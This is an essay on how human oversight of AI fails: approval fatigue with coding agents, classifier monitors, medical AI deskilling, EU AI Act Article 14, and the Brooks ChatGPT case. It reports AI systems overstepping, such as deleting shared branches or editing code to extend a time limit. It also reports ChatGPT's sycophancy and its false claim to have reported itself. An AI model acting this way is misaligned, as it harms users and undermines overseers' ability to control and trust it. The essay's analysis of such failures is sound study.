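Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. A processor switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. A study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more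 than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison group that never used the AI, so the fall could be due to anything else that changed that winter. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but the fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. A heavier workload is harder to rule out. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting the AI-assisted ones, and that busier doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

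In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign reading. Doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination, which in their view is unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' ability to spot polyps without AI lapse. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their own study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

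A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
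|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly differently after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but kept almost none of that gain in the analysis that adjusted for differences between doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but they caution that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss.

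The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and could have got used to waiting for its marks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss in performance might therefore come from a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. And a loss confined to small growths would hardly appear in a count of polyps over 5 mm. Current evidence gives more support for checking people's unaided performance than for any estimate of how quickly it declines.

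### When AI made experts better

The strongest evidence for AI assistance comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. False alarms were equally rare in both groups.

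The percentages count only cancers found at screening or in the following two years. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and 260 without it. About 82 women screened with AI and 93 screened without it were then diagnosed between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. If all of the extra 80 or so cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, that difference should have been much larger. Some of them were probably slower-growing, so the benefit to patients will take longer to establish.

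Even so, radiologists in the Swedish trial caught more of what they were looking for when they worked with an AI, while the heart-sound participants did not, but the two groups had different jobs. The AI in the Swedish trial scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Nobody had to work out during a shift whether the AI had stopped working. The trial also compared whole screening systems, so it did not measure how the radiologists behaved when the AI was wrong. They could have followed its mistakes as readily as Dratsch's radiologists did and still caught more overall, as long as the mistakes were rare.

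That depends on the tool staying as good as it was when tested. The Swedish trial used version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. An update can therefore change which women get a second radiologist, in this case probably for the better. Using the tool in a new setting can matter as much as updating it. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites and found that the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

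An organisation can find such changes by comparing thousands of cases, and Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to do more of this work. Judging first may help an organisation more than it helped the individual physicians, because it leaves a record of what people thought before the AI could influence them. In the example above, a rise from 2.6 to 4.4 disagreements in ten would be clear after a few hundred recordings, even if no single physician had noticed it.

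Screening programmes also learn about their misses, because cancers that appear later are counted in their statistics. People who oversee AI models rarely get this kind of feedback, and the models they use as judges change every few months. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound study, Neely (2026) proposes planting known errors among the cases instead and counting how many the reviewers catch.

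## Approving the actions of coding agents all day

The physicians in the heart-sound experiment judged 40 recordings in a session. A developer supervising a coding agent can face more decisions than that in a morning, nearly all about harmless requests. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and use online services. Before some of these actions, it displays a permission prompt and waits for the developer to approve or reject the action. Anthropic built its coding agent, Claude Code, around such prompts. By default, it could read files but needed approval to change anything or run most commands. Anthropic says users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code.

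A prompt usually shows the agent's proposed command. To judge it, the developer needs to know what the command will do to her files, whether she could undo it, who else depends on what it touches, and whether she asked for it. She may not be able to tell any of this from the text of the command. A command that runs a script, for example, looks equally routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports from users of AI agents and lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of them.

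Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Both commands would have looked sensible in an approval prompt. To see the problem, the user had to remember what she had asked for and, in the second case, check whose job it was.

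### What users approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported a figure of roughly 93%. If 97% of requests are fine, a careful reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when something seems worth their attention. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, which is rarely a reason to reject a single command.

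A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval prompts turned off. At some point, 62% of users have either started a session this way or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer.

New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises steadily with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports on an Anthropic study. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions, according to The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This way they can stop a bad design halfway, but it works less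 well for a deletion that takes effect at once.

*SWE-chat* (2026), which draws on coding sessions collected outside Anthropic, reports a lower interruption rate, between 3.5% and 5.2%. But users pushed back on the agent's work after roughly 46% of their instructions, so they were paying attention. They may have been watching for something other than danger. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about why they step in. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

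The survey also compared how people treat an agent's code with how they treat its requests. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they come from volunteers describing their own habits, but the results give no reason to think that warning people about the risks would be enough.

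### How attention fades

In a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment, Mitchell and colleagues offer an explanation that connects several of these findings. A person using an agent is trying to vet its actions while finishing her own work. The requests pile up, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than she can read them. She gradually loses situation awareness, her grasp of what the agent is doing and why, so each new prompt is harder to judge and she relies more on shortcuts. She also gets less practice at the work itself, and her skill may fade, as the Polish doctors' skill may have.

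Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired approvals could affect future models, though they do not show that this has happened. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users. If an approval counts as a success whether or not the user read the request, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user less careful.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and found that they relied on shortcuts to check agents' work. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. One said they just looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. Developers also tended to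 trust the agent when they knew least. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and reported that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement is reassuring only if the agents don't make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible amount of material, which seems fair. But the interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts let an error through, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. Most participants rarely watched the agent while it was running, and the shortcuts were for reviewing finished work, so applying them to permission prompts is an extrapolation.

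A plan can be a poor guide to what an agent does. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An overseer who had approved a plan to run the experiments within the limit could not have discovered this by rereading the plan.

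Public software projects provide better evidence of change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

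Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have approved more while inspecting just as closely. Better code also gives reviewers less to comment on, however, which weakens this argument. The trend did follow each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But the researchers did not measure the code's quality, and they accept that they cannot rule improvement out.

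### Rare dangers and planted ones

Even a rested reviewer has trouble spotting rare dangers. In visual search experiments, people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, partly because they stop looking sooner after a long run of empty searches. Reviewers of coding agents go through similar runs of harmless commands, although a dangerous command is a different kind of target from a shape on a screen.

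Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the bad requests she reads, but reads only one request in five. If she is as likely to read a bad request as any other, she catches 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the bad ones. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 20%, whereas reading two requests in five would double it to 36%.

Suppose she receives 100 requests a day and one in a thousand is bad. She will see a bad one about every ten working days. Reading every request for 30 seconds would take her 50 minutes a day, or about nine hours for each bad request she caught. She understandably skims, even though saving a company's database is well worth nine hours of reading.

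Airports have a similar problem with weapons in luggage. They address it with threat image projection, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a fake threat into the image of a real bag. The system records whether the screener notices, then reveals that the threat was fake. Fake threats make targets more common, which should keep screeners looking. They also let employers measure how many threats screeners catch, since real weapons are too rare for that. The studies that Mitchell and colleagues cite, including one from 2025 on the reliability and validity of the data, concern the use of threat image projection to measure performance rather than its effect on alertness.

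Measuring one reviewer this way takes a long time. If she catches five of ten planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anything from 19% to 81%. A team can estimate its overall catch rate much sooner by pooling its results.

Anthropic has used a planted error to test people who approve an agent's actions. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an artificial environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action, and it blocked 89% of them.

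| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so adding a tester to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had rejected dangerous commands at the same rate whatever the classifier decided, they would have caught about 16. The testers and the classifier made correlated errors, perhaps because the same commands looked harmless to both.

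Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If they could recognise 90% of the dangerous commands they read, they were reading roughly one prompt in five at first and one in eighteen later. Some of this decline may have arisen because the testers who reached 50 prompts were faster clickers from the start.

The experiment probably makes human review look worse than it is in ordinary use. The testers were not risking their own code, and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. But even if the real figure were three times the 13.6% measured, people would still approve most dangerous commands. Each person saw only one planted command, so the experiment does not show whether planting them regularly would keep people alert.

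Mitchell and colleagues suggest using such a supply to decide when someone needs a break or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without becoming better reviewers.

### Comparing the remedies

Reducing the number of prompts is the most direct remedy. One method is a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely but cannot reach anything outside. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its own use. The reviewer in the example would then receive 16 requests a day instead of 100, and could read them all in the time she now takes to read 20. If she did read them all, she would catch 45% of the bad requests instead of 18%, even if half of the bad requests went ahead without a prompt. A sandbox also limits the damage from requests that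 nobody reads. Its main drawback is upkeep, because someone must configure each new capability. Tasks that need network access also break the isolation. The 84% figure measures the number of prompts, not how carefully people read the remaining ones.

An organisation can also keep a short list of actions that always need a person's approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. A short list should make the remaining prompts more likely to matter, which helps with the problem of rare targets. The list is hard to write because command names alone aren't enough. Sending code to a team's private repository is routine, but sending the same code to a public one may be a leak. Listing an action also doesn't guarantee that people will review it carefully. In the same survey, 21%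 of developers often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review.

The fall from 17% to 5% within a session is a reason to give reviewers breaks, while the rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found over months is a reason to rotate reviewers, as they recommend. Neither study tested whether its respective remedy works. A new reviewer may also miss problems that the old one would have caught, because they know less about the project, and a developer working alone has nobody to take over.

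Deliberate friction means making an approval slower or more demanding. For example, Mitchell and colleagues propose asking users at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval rests on. The meal and heart-sound experiments give mixed support for friction. It takes time, and people dislike it. Adding it to every prompt would also add to the fatigue, so Passi and Singh argue that designers have to choose where to use it.

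Friction may work best when it supplies information a prompt leaves out, such as a list of the files a command would delete. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which display changes line by line, were less likely to approve several sensitive kinds of action without close review. This is only a correlation, and careful people may both inspect diffs and review actions closely.

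The last remedy is to let a classifier handle routine approvals. Anthropic introduced this in Claude Code as auto mode in March 2026, and in August made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no check. Most other actions go through a quick filter that leans towards blocking, and a slower step that reasons in writing re-examines whatever the filter blocks. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of them and the full process 0.4%.

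The reduction in false alarms came with more misses. On a set of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. Anthropic faced the same trade-off as a tired reviewer and accepted more misses to avoid frequent interruptions. The company says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a dangerous step approved. Both are Claude models, though, so they may share blind spots. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen the classifier. Its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

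Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain some of the gap.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The user can correct this mistake because she knows what she meant. She can answer "Should I delete the shared branches too?" much more easily than she can decide whether to approve a line of code. People may therefore be more useful for clarifying what they intended than for spotting dangerous commands, which the classifier did far better in the test.

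Classifiers and other automatic monitors can also produce more warnings than people can read. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report, that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week from agents working inside the company, and that people review about 50 of them. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so human reviewers are unlikely to notice a danger that those systems consistently miss.

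## A European law that asks for alert overseers and a second person

The European Union is making human oversight a legal duty for some uses of AI. *Article 14* of its AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many of those used in education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine. It places the main duty on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

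The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers at the deployer, the organisation using it, to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions. Overseers must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output when necessary, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the machine.

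Article 14's duty on automation bias concerns what overseers know, and the article does not say that their awareness has to change any decision. A provider might argue that a paragraph about the bias in the manual is enough to comply, but the general demand for effective oversight points to a stricter reading.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The National Law Review explains that stand-alone systems, such as those for employment, education and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

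### Correcting too little and too much

Warnings about automation bias help somewhat. Skitka's warning led students to follow fewer wrong directions, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports newer experiments in which a warning reduced how much people adopted an AI's bias. In one, 93% of the people who had been told about errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of the others.

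But people who notice an error may correct only part of it. *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Four answers were right in one version and only one in the other, so the fair grades were 8 and 2. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm, then asked each teacher what grade they would give.

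A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought an algorithm had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but that estimate was much less precise.

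The label therefore made teachers defer more to a harsh grade. The larger problem is that teachers left about half of the three-point error uncorrected whichever label they saw, and somewhat more than half when the grade was too generous, even though anyone could work out the fair grade from the marked answers. The teachers had little at stake because the pupil was fictional, and each graded only one exercise.

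Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the algorithm look competent. They asked the teachers about its competence only after the grading, so this explanation is tentative. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. People who are comfortable with AI are not necessarily its best overseers.

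Overseers can also do harm by intervening. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes US judges who receive an algorithm's assessment of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override a system, and these judges already can. They often override recommendations to release, which raises detention rates, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some of these overrides may be right, because a judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out, but that would not easily explain the racial difference.

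In an experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the same shadow on an X-ray can mislead both the radiologist and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

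### What a second checker adds

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas can do great harm.

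Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the two people may belong to the same organisation and that one of them may be the system's operator. Article 14 does not say whether the second person may know the first one's verdict.

This matters because a second checker helps only with errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of them misses a share m of the errors. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one person's miss tells you nothing about the other's and 1 if they always miss the same errors. If P is the share that both miss, the definition of correlation gives:

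r = (P − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Rearranging gives the share of errors that get past both:

P = m² + r·m(1 − m)

P divided by m is the share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses. The second checker catches the rest, which is a share of (1 − m)(1 − r). The table shows the results when each person misses 20% of errors.

| Correlation r | Errors both people miss | First person's misses that the second catches |
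|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Skitka's pairs, who made as many errors as students working alone, performed as if r were 1.

Some correlation between two people's misses is unavoidable because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each person always catches the easy half of the errors and misses 40% of the hard half, or 20% overall. Two people who never speak to each other will both miss 16% of the hard errors, or 8% of the total, which is a correlation of 0.25.

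Two checkers can also make the same mistake because of how an organisation arranges the check. If they see the same pair of photographs beside the same high match score, they have the same reason to accept a false match. If they took the same course, they learned to compare the same features and may neglect the same others. And if the second person knows the first verdict, they may look for a reason to contradict a colleague rather than try to identify the face themselves.

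Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Making physicians judge first did not help in the heart-sound experiment, though. People who verify a face match normally see the system's answer before they start, because that answer is what they are verifying. A deployer could instead show each verifier several similar faces without revealing which one the system chose.

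Even two separate checks can't make a very inaccurate tool reliable. Green reports that Detroit's police chief put the error rate of the city's facial recognition system at 96%. Suppose such a system returns 100 matches, 96 of them wrong, and each checker confirms all four correct matches but misses 20% of the wrong ones. One checker would let through about 19 wrong matches. Two would let through about 4 if their misses were uncorrelated, and between 11 and 12 if the correlation were 0.5. Even with uncorrelated misses, about half of the matches that both people confirmed would be wrong.

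Requiring two confirmations also lets either person block a correct match. If each independently rejects 10% of correct matches, together they will block 19%. That may be acceptable when the alternative is a wrongful arrest.

### Nurses who check together

Hospitals have much more experience with two-person checks, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second.

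In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses carried one out for 93.5% of them, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. Errors were not significantly less common with a double check than without one (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise and does not rule out a moderate benefit. There were too few independent checks to show whether they work.

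Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses when the rules did not require it. The odds of an error for these doses were 29% lower than when nurses checked alone. The nurses may have paid more attention because they had a reason to ask for help, or those who asked may have been more careful anyway. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 earlier studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. Of the three studies that the reviewers rated as good quality, one found significantly fewer errors, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks.

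NursingCenter's (2019) summary of the same review is more favourable and counts two good studies with a positive result. It reports that double checks were better at catching a wrong vial, but their advantage on complicated weight-based doses was not significant. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* argues that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. That seems reasonable, since most of the research has not tested them properly.

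*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of how well nurses follow double-checking rules. Four tested ways to improve adherence, and ten examined what affects it. Obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads and having no colleague available. The review also discusses earlier findings that a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, and that each nurse may pay less attention because the other is checking too.

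That loss of attention can cancel the benefit of a second person. If each nurse misses 20% of errors when working alone but 30% when she has a partner, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, then 19.5% of errors will get past both of them, almost the same share that one nurse working alone would miss.

Zhao and colleagues point out that studies often count a check as done when someone has documented it, which reveals little about its quality. The AI Act could have the same problem, because Recital 73 suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log could show that two people pressed a button even if the second never looked at the face.

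### Green's objection and the reply

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and his criticism of them also applies to the AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, but an agency can get round this restriction by having someone rubber-stamp each decision. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack. Automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Police officers in London judged computer-generated face matches to be correct three times as often as they really were.

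His other objection is that oversight rules can do further harm by making a bad system seem acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, who had not chosen to buy a tool that was nearly always wrong. A rule that relies on human oversight can put most of the blame on the person least able to control the system.

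Article 14 addresses part of this by not relying only on the person at the screen. The provider must build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both, and these must match the system's risks and autonomy. If a normal person cannot oversee the system effectively, the provider has arguably failed to meet its obligation. Gaube and colleagues likewise describe oversight as work for several groups. A radiologist might correct individual reports while developers look for declining accuracy across many cases and a compliance officer has the authority to demand changes.

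Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it doesn't show that the overseers can do their part. Green wants agencies to prove that they can before adopting an algorithm, by testing how people use it, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would do the job. He also wants agencies to get public or democratic approval. None of the policies he reviewed required such tests in advance. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective but does not itself set a test of effectiveness.

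*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. The children's hospital would have scored well on a checklist that covered only whether two people had checked, even though 99% of the required checks were not independent. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, proposes requiring overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system and giving them regular practice working without it. They would probably have to repeat the demonstration, since skills can fade.

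A deployer of a face-matching system could run a simple experiment by planting known false matches among the real ones and recording each person's verdict before the two of them talk. If each person accepted 20 of 100 planted matches, and 12 of those were the same, the correlation between their errors would be 0.5, and the second person would be catching only 8 of the first one's 20 mistakes.

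## A man who asked a chatbot to check its own mathematics

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, came to believe that he had founded a new branch of mathematics. Nobody had the job of confirming his results, and he most often checked them with ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that had helped him develop them. Brooks was a private user who had dropped out of high school and did not understand the code he was running. But like professional overseers, he asked a model to evaluate work it had helped produce.

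*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes the case in detail. On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT what mathematicians are really finding when they find more digits of pi. He then suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages, ChatGPT was placing him ahead of some of the most advanced thinkers in physics. Brooks and ChatGPT named the theory chronoarithmics and applied it to encryption. By 15 May, Brooks was warning the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police that he could break the codes that protect banks and governments. He later believed he had decoded a message from aliens.

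Fortune (2025), drawing on the New York Times investigation, reports that the conversation took 300 hours over about three weeks and ran to more than a million words. Milton dates it from 6 to 24 May, which is 19 days. That would average almost 16 hours a day, so the 300 hours may include time when the chat was open but Brooks was doing something else.

Brooks had doubts throughout, and according to Futurism he asked for an honest opinion of his ideas more than 50 times. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on one conversation of more than 200 messages. The classifiers labelled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91% as flattering Brooks for being unique. These are automatic labels on a small part of the record, and some of the agreement may have been harmless.

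### An answer to every objection

Many of Brooks's objections were good. When he pointed out that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. When he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, it wrote several paragraphs arguing that it was not. His brother thought he was manic, and ChatGPT wrote a long message with a section on why he was not having delusions of grandeur.

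Each of ChatGPT's replies addressed an objection, and some were reasonable taken alone. But a reply like the one about Leonardo only removes a reason for doubt, without giving any reason to think the theory is true. Brooks never decided in advance what would make him give the theory up, so each objection stopped counting against it once ChatGPT had written an answer.

Meanwhile the technical work piled up, including Python code that ran for hours on an old laptop, a patent application, and disclosure packages for security agencies. A language model can produce this much work for an empty idea as easily as for a good one. People who can't follow the work may still take its quantity as evidence for the idea, because a person would rarely put so much effort into an empty one.

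By a rough calculation, ChatGPT's reassurance was very weak evidence for Brooks's theory. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks 86% of the time about a worthless theory. Even if it would have agreed with a correct theory every time, one agreement should have multiplied the odds that the theory was right by only 1/0.86, or about 1.16. Someone who gave the theory one chance in a thousand should still have given it about one in a thousand afterwards. Treating 50 reassurances as independent opinions would have multiplied those odds almost 1,900 times and left that person 65% sure. But the reassurances came from one model reacting to much the same text, so the later ones added almost no evidence.

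### Why asking again did not help

A chatbot produces each message from an input that includes its earlier ones. When Brooks asked ChatGPT for a check in the same conversation, that input included pages of its own praise. He also asked hopefully, and a question like "Do I sound crazy?" invites reassurance, unlike "Which step is wrong?"

Training made this worse, because developers shape models partly with human ratings, and raters tend to favour persuasive answers even when they are untrue. This can produce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI had withdrawn an especially sycophantic update about a week before Brooks asked about pi, but removing it was evidently not enough. Another recent update let ChatGPT remember details from a user's earlier chats, so even a new conversation might have been influenced by previous ones.

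In mid-May Brooks took the theory to a different model, Google's Gemini, which replied that if the theory were viable he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he realised that his questions had been leading, so he opened a new Gemini chat, described the work as a hypothetical case and asked for the odds that it was wrong. Gemini put the chance of such a discovery close to zero. Brooks then spent half an hour relaying messages between the two chatbots until ChatGPT said that none of it was real. He had changed the framing and started a new chat at the same time, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

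ChatGPT's confession was not much better as evidence than its praise, because it was still agreeing with Brooks, who was now accusing it. It also wrote that it had reported itself to people at OpenAI. Adler knew that it had no way to do this, and OpenAI confirmed that he was right.

Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he had no history of mental illness. A researcher at an AI company has colleagues and training that he lacked, and is much less likely to have a crisis like his. But at the end of a long session, she may also ask the model that wrote her analysis whether the analysis is sound, hoping for a yes. Because a slightly inflated test result is far more believable than a message from aliens, her mistake could be harder to notice.

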